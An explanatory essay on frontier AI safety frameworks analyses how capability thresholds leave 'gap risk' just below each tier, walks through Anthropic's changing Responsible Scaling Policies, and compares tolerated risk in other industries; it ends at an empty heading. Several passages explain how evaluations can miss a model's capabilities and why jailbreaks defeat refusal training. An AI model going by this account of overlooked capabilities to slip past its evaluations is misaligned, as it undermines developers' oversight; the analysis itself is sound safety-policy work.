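# The risk accepted just below AI capability thresholds

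## How tiered safeguards leave risk below each threshold

In a safety framework, an AI developer publishes which large dangers it will test its most advanced models for and which protections it will apply if it finds them. These dangers include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and AI research that speeds up AI development. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that works on testing AI models. Nine of the twelve used capability thresholds, which are the levels of dangerous capability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards.

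Models that reach a capability threshold get stronger safeguards, while models below it keep the ones they had. A model that just misses the threshold may be nearly as dangerous as one that just reaches it, but it is released to the public with the weaker safeguards. Gap risk is the risk that remains with such a model after accounting for the safeguards it does have. How large this risk can get depends on how thresholds, tests and safeguards work together.

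### Thresholds, tests and baseline safeguards

Most thresholds are the "if" half of an if-then commitment, in which a developer promises that if a model has a given capability, given safeguards must be in place, and that it will delay if they are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In his running example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get hold of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) had described the same idea from the developer's side, saying that a company should specify what level of capability it can handle safely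 with its current protections. A system of tiered safeguards is a series of such promises, each with a higher threshold and heavier protections than the one before.

Developers run evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. In the weapons example, the ideal evaluation would give determined people without expertise some basic equipment and the model, give a control group everything except the model, and ask both groups to make the weapon. The difference in their success would be the model's uplift, meaning how much it improves a person's performance on a harmful task compared with other available tools. This experiment is too dangerous to run, so developers use substitutes ranging from laboratory work with a harmless pathogen to written questions about chemistry and biology. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, the easy, cheap tests were the most common. A model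 that does badly on easy questions would probably give poor weapons advice, but one that does well may or may not give good advice, so the developer then needs a harder test.

Models below a threshold still have baseline safeguards. Developers train them to refuse dangerous requests and keep their weights under some degree of security. But in 2024, certain patterns of dialogue ("jailbreaks") could get a model to cooperate with nearly any task. Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose without the safeguards under discussion, and residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in force.

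### The inability argument

When a model's results come back below the threshold, the developer can argue for releasing it on the grounds that it can't do the dangerous thing, whatever the quality of its safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, state the claim as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". They regard this inability argument as the simplest and best understood kind of safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a developer could claim that a system is safe because it crosses none of the capability thresholds in the company's framework. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that they would typically use evaluations to argue that the model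 lacks the requisite capabilities, "and so no mitigations are required".

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) break down the argument that a model is too weak for anyone to cause a catastrophe with it. A red team (testers who play the attacker) works out how someone could cause a catastrophe with the unrestricted model, then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model unable to do them could not carry out those strategies either. The developer trains the model further on the proxy tasks, and it still fails them. The conclusion follows only if the extra training brings out whatever ability the model has, the model stays incapable for as long as it is in use, and the red team is roughly as inventive as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues think this last condition could be difficult to justify, because users can wrap a model in extra software, known as scaffolding, that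 the testers never thought of.

If all of it holds, the developer has shown that the model can't do X, but has shown nothing about a model that can do most of X. One sample risk in the template by Goemans and colleagues is a model that lets a technical non-expert work as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier of attacker up. A model passes if it can't raise the non-expert to the apprentice's standard, even if it raises them most of the way. In the Carnegie Endowment primer's weapons example, the threshold is a "substantial chance" of success for someone with perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a footnote suggests reading that as greater than 10 percent. A model that gave this person a 9 percent chance would be below the threshold, but it would be hard to call it safe.

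The template's designers start from the least sophisticated capabilities that could do harm, so that little risk should remain below a low enough threshold. Companies also recognize degrees of danger. Microsoft's framework, as METR quotes it, has a "medium" level for a model that gives an existing expert some assistance with a known weapons threat, and a separate "high" level for meaningful uplift. The remaining risk therefore depends on where the thresholds sit and what happens between them.

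### The sawtooth

A made-up example shows what tiered safeguards do to risk as models improve. Take one kind of catastrophe, and let inherent risk be the chance per year that a model causes it with only baseline safeguards in place. The developer sets two thresholds. At threshold A the inherent risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, and at threshold B it is 1 in 100. The safeguards that come on at A cut risk a hundredfold. (No real framework contains these figures. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, do use a 0.01 percent rise in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon, which is the same 1 in 10,000, to illustrate what a company could be accepting when it deploys a system.)

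As a weak model becomes steadily more capable, no safeguards beyond the baseline apply until it reaches threshold A. Its residual risk therefore equals its inherent risk, and both rise to 1 in 10,000 just below A. At A, new safeguards cut the residual risk by a factor of 100, to 1 in a million. Between A and B, the inherent risk grows another hundredfold, to 1 in 100, while the safeguards stay the same, so the residual risk is back to 1 in 10,000 just below B. B's safeguards then reduce it again, so residual risk plotted against capability has a sawtooth shape.

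The height of each tooth follows a simple rule:

peak residual risk = inherent risk at the next threshold ÷ reduction from the safeguards already in force

Below A the reduction is 1, because no tiered safeguards are in force yet.

The developer in this example has accepted a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, whether or not anyone wrote the number down. That figure is its implied risk tolerance, the highest level of risk it accepts. Ideally, a developer would state its tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that setting any two of risk tolerance, capability threshold and safeguard strength determines the third. The paper also found that no AI developer had explicitly set a tolerance in the form it recommends. Companies instead defined one implicitly through their choice of safeguards, in a way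 most outsiders can't interpret.

Now add a middle tier where the inherent risk is 1 in 1,000, with safeguards that cut risk by a further factor of ten. Just short of the middle tier the residual risk is 1 in 1,000 divided by 100, or 1 in 100,000. At the tier it drops to 1 in a million. Just short of B it has climbed back to 1 in 100 divided by 1,000, which is 1 in 100,000 again. One tall tooth has become two short ones, each a tenth of the height. (The extra tenfold cut does half of this work. A new threshold with no new safeguards behind it would change nothing.)

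The peak risk below A is still 1 in 10,000, because no tier between A and B can reduce the risk from a model that never reaches A. This peak is now ten times higher than any other on the line.

Acting early can lower the first peak. Suppose the developer switches on A's safeguards when the inherent risk reaches 3 in 100,000, instead of waiting for 1 in 10,000. The gap between those two points is a safety buffer. A developer might mark its start with an alert threshold, a test result indicating that the model may soon reach the capability threshold. The first peak is now 3 in 100,000, a little under a third of its old height. Residual risk then falls to 3 in 10 million, climbs to 1 in a million by the time the model reaches A, and follows the same line as before from there.

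| Arrangement | Peak before A's safeguards | Peak below middle tier | Peak below B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds A and B only | 1 in 10,000 | no such tier | 1 in 10,000 |
| Middle tier added | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middle tier, and early action at A | 3 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Even with both changes, the first peak is the tallest. The developer would have to act at a risk of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the risk at A, to lower it to the height of the others.

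In practice, buffers are measured in quantities other than risk. Anthropic's first policy, for instance, used a sixfold margin in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. How much such a margin reduces risk depends on how steeply risk rises with effective compute, which nobody has measured for catastrophic harm. A sixfold margin lowers the peak risk sixfold if risk grows in proportion to effective compute, and 36-fold if it grows with the square.

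The example assumes that safeguards built for A keep cutting risk a hundredfold all the way to B, but those safeguards will probably become less effective as the model becomes worth a serious attacker's effort. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, notes that a model useful to state weapons programs may need stronger protections than one useful to lone amateurs, since states can put far more effort into jailbreaking or stealing it. If the hundredfold cut had fallen to twentyfold by the time the model neared B, the second peak (without the middle tier) would be 1 in 2,000. The example also assumes that every catastrophe is equally severe. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower acceptable probabilities for more severe outcomes, and by that standard a peak of 1 in 10,000 may be unacceptable below B even if it was acceptable below A.

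### Gap risk, excess risk and overshoot

People may object to a model just below a threshold for different reasons, which are worth separating because they call for different remedies.

Gap risk can be deliberate. If the developer in the example has decided after careful thought that 1 in 10,000 a year is tolerable, a model just short of A poses the risk the developer meant to accept. The threshold and the tests are working as intended, though a critic can still argue that the tolerance is too generous.

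Excess risk comes from a threshold set too high. Suppose the developer's tolerance is 1 in 100,000 but threshold A is still set at 1 in 10,000. Models just below A then carry ten times the risk the developer intends to accept, even if every evaluation works perfectly. Koessler and colleagues thought it unclear whether companies' capability thresholds kept risk to an acceptable level, and warned that a company that sets thresholds without estimating risk may inadvertently set them at different levels of risk for different capabilities. A company may also set a threshold that is too strict if it considers only whether a capability could cause a disaster and not how likely the disaster is. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suspected that Anthropic's thresholds were too high. Its *Responsible Scaling* recommended risk thresholds informed by what other industries tolerate,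 and expected them to be lower than Anthropic's.

Overshoot happens when a model has passed a correctly placed threshold but testing hasn't revealed this to the developer. The developer may have tested too rarely while capability was rising fast, or the testers may never have got the model's best performance, since a model can look incapable until someone prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it more tools. Suppose the true inherent risk is 3 in 10,000 while the tests place the model just under A. Its residual risk is then also 3 in 10,000, three times the highest point on the sawtooth. Financial incentives can also contribute to overshoot. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), relays an argument Anthropic gave when it rewrote its policy in February 2026 that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher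 threshold, because this would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

Buffers complicate this division because a developer may want one to lower the peak risk or to allow for error in its tests, and the same buffer can't fully do both. In the example, if the evaluations understate risk a little more than threefold, the true risk is already 1 in 10,000 when the developer acts on a reading of 3 in 100,000. The error uses up the whole buffer, so the peak is as high as it would be without one.

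### Time, models and domains

The figures so far are annual risks for one model and one kind of catastrophe. The total risk to society depends on how long models stay near a peak and how many models there are.

Suppose the annual residual risk rises from 1 in a million just after threshold A to 1 in 10,000 just short of threshold B over two years, growing by the same percentage each month. The accumulated risk over those two years is about 4 in 100,000, and half of it falls in the last three and a half months. If progress then stalls and the developer's best model stays just short of B for another year, that year adds 1 in 10,000, more than twice the total from the previous two years. High risk just below a threshold therefore matters much more when models stay there for a long time.

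Clymer and colleagues handle this by judging risk over a deployment window, the period an approval lasts, and reassessing it before anyone extends the window. The window has no clear end for a model with public weights, because a developer can't effectively take such a model offline once others have copied it, as Goemans and colleagues point out. A model's danger can also change while the model remains below a threshold, since someone may find better scaffolding for it. Koessler and colleagues add that risk depends on how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are, and how well society has prepared, and all of these can change even if the model doesn't.

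If ten companies each have a comparable model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, the total risk is close to 1 in 1,000, provided each model adds a separate chance of disaster. The total is lower if the same few attackers would use whichever model was handiest. Risk also adds up across domains, so a model just below the thresholds for biology, cyber operations and AI research, at 1 in 10,000 each, carries a risk of about 3 in 10,000. Developers make inability arguments one domain at a time, and Goemans and colleagues point out that this assumes risks that are acceptable individually are also acceptable together. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. A threshold for one capability of one company's model doesn't measure that total.

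### Karnofsky's case for waiting

Why use thresholds at all, when safeguards could tighten a little with each improvement? Karnofsky's answer is cost. The *Sketch* sets out five criteria for what he calls a tripwire capability, his term for the capability that triggers the "then" half of a commitment:

- The capability connects to a plausible threat.
- Cutting the risk to a low level could take challenging safeguards, such as reliable resistance to jailbreaks or strong security for the weights.
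- Without those safeguards the potential damage is very high. He looked for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion, or both.
- The description is concrete enough to guide the design of "limit evals".
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

This produced six candidates, including advice that would let a non-expert produce a chemical or biological weapon, help that would raise a middling state's cyber operations to the top tier, and the automation of AI research. Karnofsky calls all of this a sketch and discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

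Limit evals are the hardest tests of a capability that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. In the weapons case, the model would have to guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Limit evals are mainly useful for judging tests that are easier to run. An easier test is informative if a model would have to pass it before it could pass the limit eval, because failing it is then enough to show that the model would fail the limit eval too. If a model passes the limit eval, there is no practical way left to show that it lacks the capability, and the developer should arguably act as though the model has it. Limit evals therefore protect well against overshoot but less well against gap risk, because a model that takes the amateur through most of the task and then gets stuck still fails.

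The criterion about challenging safeguards gives Karnofsky an answer to the complaint that "nothing new" happens between thresholds. He writes that a risk needs no if-then commitment if quick, cheap measures can deal with it, and that developers can adopt those measures "as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible". Only the expensive safeguards wait for the threshold. In the worked example, if cheap measures cut risk tenfold from early on, the peak below A falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, a larger reduction than the buffer achieved. The later peaks also fall tenfold, as long as the cheap and expensive measures don't merely stop the same attacks.

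The complaint is therefore wrong about the scheme as Karnofsky describes it, but it may be right about what developers do. His remark about easy measures explains what to leave out of an if-then commitment, so those measures come with no test and no promise of delay. A developer can keep all its commitments and still skip them. Shah and colleagues say that, for misuse, Google DeepMind checks an unprotected model for the capability to cause severe harm and introduces mitigations only if it finds that capability. Read literally, this means that Google DeepMind introduces even the easy measures only once a model reaches the threshold.

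Easy safeguards may also be weak against serious attackers. Resistance to jailbreaks counts as a challenging safeguard because the easy version, training a model to refuse, fails against a determined user. If the easy safeguards cut the risk from serious attackers by only a factor of 1.5, the peak risk below A is still about 1 in 15,000.

The case for waiting to adopt costly safeguards is fairly strong on its own premises. Karnofsky says that in principle a safeguard should prevent more expected damage than it costs, including the cost of delaying useful applications. If a $100 billion catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected damage is $10 million a year, so safeguards costing $50 million a year would not be worth it. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected damage is $100 million a year, and the same safeguards would be worth it. Based on estimates of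 what COVID-19 cost, he considers trillions of dollars in damage plausible for a biological weapon. The same gap can therefore be sensible or reckless depending on how severe the catastrophe would be, which nobody knows well. He also attaches no probabilities to "nontrivial" and "substantial".

The cost argument also supports smaller steps between tiers than most people would infer from it. Each safeguard has its own cost, and so its own break-even level of risk. Better security for the weights might be worth its cost at one level and round-the-clock monitoring at another. The argument gives no reason for a developer to hold back all its safeguards and apply them together at a single threshold. Introducing them at different levels of risk would mean adding tiers.

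The better defence of a few large steps is that they can make developers work urgently on risk mitigations, which Karnofsky described in February 2026, in *responsible scaling policy v3*, as an original goal of these policies. A threshold can do this if developers must halt when they reach it without the safeguards. The blogger thezvi reports, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Karnofsky now considers the strategy of specific commitments an error and that Anthropic's revised policy abandoned, among other things, a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. This matters for the sawtooth because the risk drops at each threshold only if the developer waits for the safeguards. If it passes A without them and releases the model anyway, the residual risk keeps climbing along the inherent line, towards 1 in 100.

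## Anthropic's first safety levels and their sixfold buffer, 2023 to 2024

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2, then its current model, at ASL-2. It thought the requirements for ASL-3, the next level of risk, might become relevant within a year or two.

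### What a model just short of ASL-3 was spared

A model could reach ASL-3 through either misuse risk or autonomy. It met the misuse criterion if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. (Anthropic had in mind thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.) It met the autonomy criterion if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Either ability counted if someone could bring it out with extra work costing less than 1 percent of the original training. That is enough money to remove a model's training to refuse, so Anthropic ignored refusals when it assigned a level, and the levels therefore tracked inherent risk.

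| Protection | ASL-2 | ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the weights | Defence against opportunistic thieves | Theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states |
| Testing of safeguards | No set standard | World-class experts must fail to get help that significantly enables a catastrophe |
| Monitoring | Classifier for harmful prompts and answers | Also 30-day logs and checks on Anthropic's own staff |
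| Jailbreaks | A channel for user reports | Also prompt fixes, with a maximum response time |

A model just short of ASL-3 still refused dangerous requests and had a classifier to detect them, but Anthropic didn't have to show that either safeguard would stop a determined expert. Anthropic justified this by saying that ASL-2 models "do not carry significant risk of causing a catastrophe". If that was true, gap risk was close to zero. But a model could noticeably raise the risk of catastrophe without raising it "substantially", a term Anthropic did not quantify.

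### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic said it was worried that a training run could carry a model past ASL-3 before anyone noticed, because models come in discrete sizes and serious tests take time. It therefore aimed for tests that would trigger at one sixth of the effective compute of a model that belonged at ASL-3. It would repeat them after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. If a test triggered, Anthropic would pause training until the ASL-3 security measures were in place, and would not release the model until the deployment measures were ready too.

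Suppose Anthropic tests a model at just under one sixth of the threshold, and the test doesn't trigger. The next compute-based test comes at four times that level, or two thirds of the threshold. This test does trigger, leaving a factor of 1.5 between the model and the threshold.

In the worst case, the first test to trigger comes at two thirds of the threshold. If it is equally likely to come anywhere in the fourfold interval (on a logarithmic scale), it will typically come at about a third of the threshold, with a factor of three to spare. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could safely continue during the tests. If a run uses compute at a steady rate and takes 60 days to reach two thirds of the threshold, the testers have another 30 days before it reaches the threshold.

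The same arithmetic matters for gap risk, because Anthropic could release a model between tests. If the last model tested was at one sixth of the threshold, a model with 3.9 times its effective compute could be close to two thirds of the threshold and need no new test until the three-month date. In the earlier worked example, the inherent risk at threshold A was 1 in 10,000 a year. If risk grows in proportion to effective compute, a model at one sixth of A poses a risk of 1 in 60,000 a year, and a model at two thirds poses 1 in 15,000. The sixfold buffer could then lower the peak risk by as little as a third. If risk grows with the square of effective compute, the peak falls to 1 in 22,500, which is more than 40 percent of the risk at the threshold.

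### What the remaining margin depends on

These figures hold only if danger rises smoothly with effective compute. In May 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that each new generation of models had emergent capabilities, which made it unusually hard to anticipate what future models would do. The first test would give no warning of a capability that appears suddenly between one sixth and two thirds of the threshold.

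There was no ASL-3 model to compare with, so nobody could check whether a test triggered at the intended sixfold buffer. For autonomy, Anthropic chose a pass mark by judgement. It listed five placeholder tasks, each meant to take an expert two to eight hours, such as writing a simple worm that spreads between badly defended machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and the test triggered if the model passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic described the 50 percent mark as a conservative way to implement the buffer, but it gave no calculation linking 50 percent to a factor of six. With five tasks, the score moves in steps of 20 percentage points, which is probably too coarse to place a model within a factor of 1.5.

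The testers also have to get the best out of the model. Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a model can do. It later estimated informally that, across the industry, improvements after training had been worth a threefold increase in effective compute each year. At that rate, the worst-case margin, a factor of 1.5, would be gone if the testers' methods lagged an attacker's by about four and a half months.

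Improvements made after training, such as better prompting or tools, also add to the growth in compute between tests. Anthropic proposed to track effective compute through measures such as how well a model predicts test text, which wouldn't detect these improvements. The table applies the threefold yearly estimate to a model just below the trigger and assumes flawless tests.

| Change since the missed trigger | Share of the ASL-3 threshold |
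|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Four times the effective compute | 67% |
| The same, plus three months of gains after training | 88% |
| The same, plus six months of gains after training | 115% |

In theory, the scheme worked if Anthropic retested every three months, but it would not have worked with retests every six months. Even with three-month retests, 12 percent is a small margin for tests this rough.

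### Yellow lines for Claude 3

By the time Anthropic tested its Claude 3 models in 2024, it distinguished red lines from yellow lines. A red line was a capability that would be too risky to store or deploy under ASL-2. A yellow line was an easier test, designed so that any model that failed it would also fail the red-line test. For example, testers might leave out the step of registering a misspelled web address, because there are only so many good misspellings. If a model crossed a yellow line, Anthropic had to pause until it had stronger safeguards, or design and run new tests showing that the model was still below the red line.

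The yellow line for autonomy was 50 percent on a suite of five tasks. This caused confusion because Anthropic defined ASL-3 by a 50 percent success rate in one passage of the 2023 policy and treated 50 percent as a warning sign in another. One critic accused the company of turning a threshold into a mere warning, then withdrew the accusation and accepted that the policy was ambiguous. Anthropic employees also disagreed about where the sixfold margin was. One placed it between the red line and real danger, so that the yellow line added a second margin. Another said the dangerous capability would definitely be present at the red line, which leaves the distance between the yellow and red lines as the only margin.

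Claude 3 Opus, the largest of the models, stayed below the yellow lines. Anthropic's teams estimated that with three more months of elicitation work and no further pretraining, the model would have a 30 percent chance of crossing the autonomy line, a 30 percent chance of crossing at least one of the lines for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and a 5 percent chance of crossing the line for cyber operations. An employee who had contributed to the estimates warned against reading too much into them, partly because some of the uncertainty was about tests Anthropic hadn't designed yet. The same employee thought it reasonable to carry on whatever the probability, since crossing a yellow line would lead only to a pause.

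That is a fair answer if yellow lines were well below the danger. But the employee also said that Anthropic would ideally keep updating the yellow-line tests to stay ahead of its models until the safeguards were ready. If the red line stays where it is, each harder test moves the yellow line closer to it. A buffer that the developer may shrink whenever a model is about to enter it protects much less than a fixed one.

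### From a fixed margin to "sufficiently far"

In October 2024 the company dropped the sixfold figure. Under version 2.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" below each capability threshold. The case had four parts:

- an account of the most likely and serious ways someone could use the model to cause harm
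- tests giving strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills
- a demonstration that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources can't get useful results from a version without safety training
- informal forecasts of how much the results would improve before the next round of testing

Anthropic said it dropped the figure because the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to determine precisely how large the buffer should be. It also argued that fixed tests can miss new risks or turn out too conservative, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. The first reason is hard to dispute, since Anthropic had never shown that its tests triggered early enough to provide a sixfold buffer.

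The new version also required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. This could narrow the gap considerably, because it is hardest to show this for a model near the threshold. Anthropic described its use of ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 as "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

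However, the fourfold testing interval stayed, and the interval for gains after training doubled to six months. By the table's figures, a model could grow nearly sevenfold between full assessments, so "sufficiently far" would have to mean a factor of about seven to guarantee that it stayed below the threshold. Anthropic promised some headroom in case someone modified or stole a model in the months after testing, but admitted that these effects were very difficult to estimate. Under a footnote, if a model is "just barely below the threshold", the Responsible Scaling Officer (the executive in charge of the policy) "may choose" to allow less than a fourfold increase before ASL-3 measures are in place. This leaves the decision to one person and limits only further training, so the model that is already just below the threshold keeps its ASL-2 safeguards.

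Anthropic lengthened the testing interval from three months to six because the shorter schedule had made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. Anthropic reported in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. Some evaluations had also lacked standard techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or sampling several answers and keeping the best. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because its models were still far enough from the thresholds. A member of its stress-testing team later called the shortfall in elicitation significant, but agreed that the distance had been large enough. One critic thought six months was fine for the time being but would become uncomfortable as models got closer to being dangerous. That seems right, because a longer interval adds little risk when a model is far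 below a threshold, but Anthropic applied the same interval at every distance.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, objected more broadly that Anthropic had replaced precise definitions with descriptions and was asking the public to trust it. Others replied that the old definitions had never been precise, since the autonomy tasks were only placeholders. The sixfold figure was a poor measurement, but outsiders could at least ask whether Anthropic had met it. They can't judge whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold without seeing the company's case and agreeing on what counts as far. Anthropic went further in the same direction in version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which rejected fixed lists of controls for future capability levels as too rigid.

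The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide each case, a step that a commenter highlighted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong discussion. If they chose to deploy, they would share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy. Critics wanted strong third-party audits. An Anthropic employee answered that no outside group could yet carry one out, and METR staff replied that companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's own capacity.

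### Higher thresholds and a thinner baseline

The change to the autonomy threshold probably widened the gap most. In 2023, a model that passed half of the two-to-eight-hour tasks needed ASL-3 protections. In 2024, Anthropic turned this level into a checkpoint. If a model could do a wide range of software engineering tasks of that length, Anthropic would test it further. Anthropic aimed to meet, or nearly meet, the ASL-3 security standard by the time a model reached this checkpoint.

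The standard became compulsory only when a model reached a new threshold for AI research. The model would have to be able to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, which is far more than a day's programming, or to speed up progress dramatically. Anthropic defined the second condition as roughly a 1,000-fold rise in effective compute in one year, compared with an average of about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024.

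Anthropic said it had set the original threshold before it understood the threats well, and now believed that replication abilities at that level didn't require ASL-3. If so, the 2023 threshold was stricter than necessary, and models just below it posed little risk. But models just below the 2024 threshold are much more capable and can have the same ASL-2 safeguards. The checkpoint is useful as an alert threshold because a model that fails it is clearly well short of automating research. A model that passes it gets more scrutiny, but not necessarily stronger safeguards.

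Anthropic also removed cyber operations from the triggers in 2024. The year before, it had counted cyberattacks among the kinds of misuse that could put a model at ASL-3. Now it moved them to a list of capabilities under investigation, with no set threshold, and allowed itself to test for them before or after deployment. It said that the right threshold and safeguards weren't yet clear and that the same abilities might help defenders. Those are reasons to be unsure where to set a threshold, but without one, no level of cyber capability makes stronger safeguards compulsory.

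Anthropic also changed its position on competitors. In 2023 it refused to count other companies' language models as part of the background risk, reasoning that danger from their models wouldn't make danger from its own acceptable. In 2024 it reserved the right to lower its required safeguards, and so accept more risk from its own models, if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It argued that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small, and promised in that case to press the US government for regulation.

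Anthropic added a bug bounty for universal jailbreaks (methods that get past a model's refusals on almost any subject) to its baseline safeguards, the ASL-2 standard. It removed a commitment to guard against scaled attacks and distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model to imitate it. Its reason was that models under ASL-2 "have not yet reached potentially harmful Capability Thresholds". That is a good reason for a model far below a threshold, but applying it to a model just below one assumes that there is no gap risk. Anthropic would also be unable to monitor or withdraw a distilled copy.

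## Putting a number on the tolerated risk

Anthropic's first two policies used words such as "substantially" and "sufficiently far" to describe the risk it would accept. Regulators in nuclear power, aviation and shipping often use a number. In March 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which suspected that Anthropic's thresholds were too high, compared them with such numbers.

### What regulators tolerate elsewhere

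IAPS looked at societal risk, the risk that a single event kills many people. Regulators often set stricter limits for it than for isolated deaths, which are harder to prevent. Its figures came from a 2016 survey by Flamberg and colleagues, which covered several industries and countries but was not exhaustive. For an event that kills 1,000 people or more, the most permissive limit was 1 in 10,000 a year. The UK's Health and Safety Executive chose that limit in 1991 and later tightened it tenfold, though the International Maritime Organization still uses the original figure for some purposes. The Czech Republic had the strictest limit, 1 in 10 billion a year for hazardous facilities, which many of them may be unable to meet.

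Many regulators also set a lower level, usually a hundredth of the maximum, at which they consider a risk "broadly acceptable". Koessler and colleagues give two examples of this hundredfold gap from another survey, again for 1,000 deaths.

| Regulator and activity | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
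| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in 1 billion a year | 1 in 100 billion a year |

In many industries, an operator whose risk falls between the two levels must keep reducing it until further cuts would cost far more than they are worth. Anthropic's safety levels had no equivalent requirement for models between two thresholds.

The British and Swiss limits differ by a factor of 100,000, so a company's promise to follow other industries means very little unless the company says which one. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their figures from other industries or countries, and that few had systematically compared costs and benefits. The maritime industry is an exception. It looked at aviation to work out how much benefit should justify the risk of one death, measuring benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would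 work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as basic scientific advances.

The limits also apply to different units. UK nuclear limits are for one plant over one year, while a US aviation limit is for one hour of flight. It isn't obvious whether the AI equivalent of a plant is a model, a company or the whole industry.

### The proposal for ASL-3 and ASL-4

IAPS "very tentatively" suggested that companies set their ASL-4 threshold, or its equivalent, within the range of maximum tolerances, and their ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower. If a company chose the most permissive figure, its ASL-4 threshold would be 1 in 10,000 a year and its ASL-3 threshold 1 in a million a year.

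Both figures are for inherent risk, meaning the risk before mitigation. Other industries usually estimate an activity's risk, add safety measures if it is over the limit, and then estimate it again, so their limits apply to the risk that remains. IAPS took its numbers from these industries but applied them to inherent risk, which is stricter.

This would keep gap risk low. A model just below ASL-4 would have an inherent risk of almost 1 in 10,000 and would already have ASL-3 safeguards. If those safeguards cut the risk a hundredfold, the residual risk would be 1 in a million, the same as the peak just below ASL-3. Even if they did nothing, the model would still be within the maximum tolerance.

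In 2023 Anthropic tentatively proposed that a model would reach ASL-4 for misuse once AI had become the primary source of risk in a major area, such as biological weapons. IAPS took this to mean that the risk from AI would have to equal the risk from everything else. It cited a 2017 estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who put the non-AI risk of a bioweapons disaster killing more than 1,000 people at over 1 in 100 a year. On that reading, AI could add a risk of about 1 in 100 a year before a model needed ASL-4 safeguards, which is a hundred times the most permissive limit in the survey.

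The comparison makes Anthropic look worse than it should, because the 1 in 100 is also risk before mitigation. A model just below ASL-4 would have ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic meant to withstand attempts by world-class experts. But those safeguards would have to cut the risk a hundredfold to bring it down to the maximum tolerance, and 10,000-fold to reach the "broadly acceptable" level of 1 in a million.

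IAPS also objected that a threshold tied to the non-AI risk moves when that risk moves. If advances in biotechnology raised the non-AI risk to 10 percent a year, the risk from AI could also rise to 10 percent before ASL-4 applied. If better defences lowered the non-AI risk, a model could reach ASL-4 without becoming more dangerous. A company could also pick whichever published estimate of the non-AI risk suited it. IAPS preferred an absolute limit on the added risk, and gave the example of a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI.

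Even a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for biological weapons, since it applies to events that kill at least 1,000 people. IAPS recommended proportionally lower tolerances for larger disasters. In strict proportion, the tolerance for a million deaths would be 1 in 10 million. The Carnegie Endowment primer cites an estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from COVID-19, so a disaster on that scale is possible.

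### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

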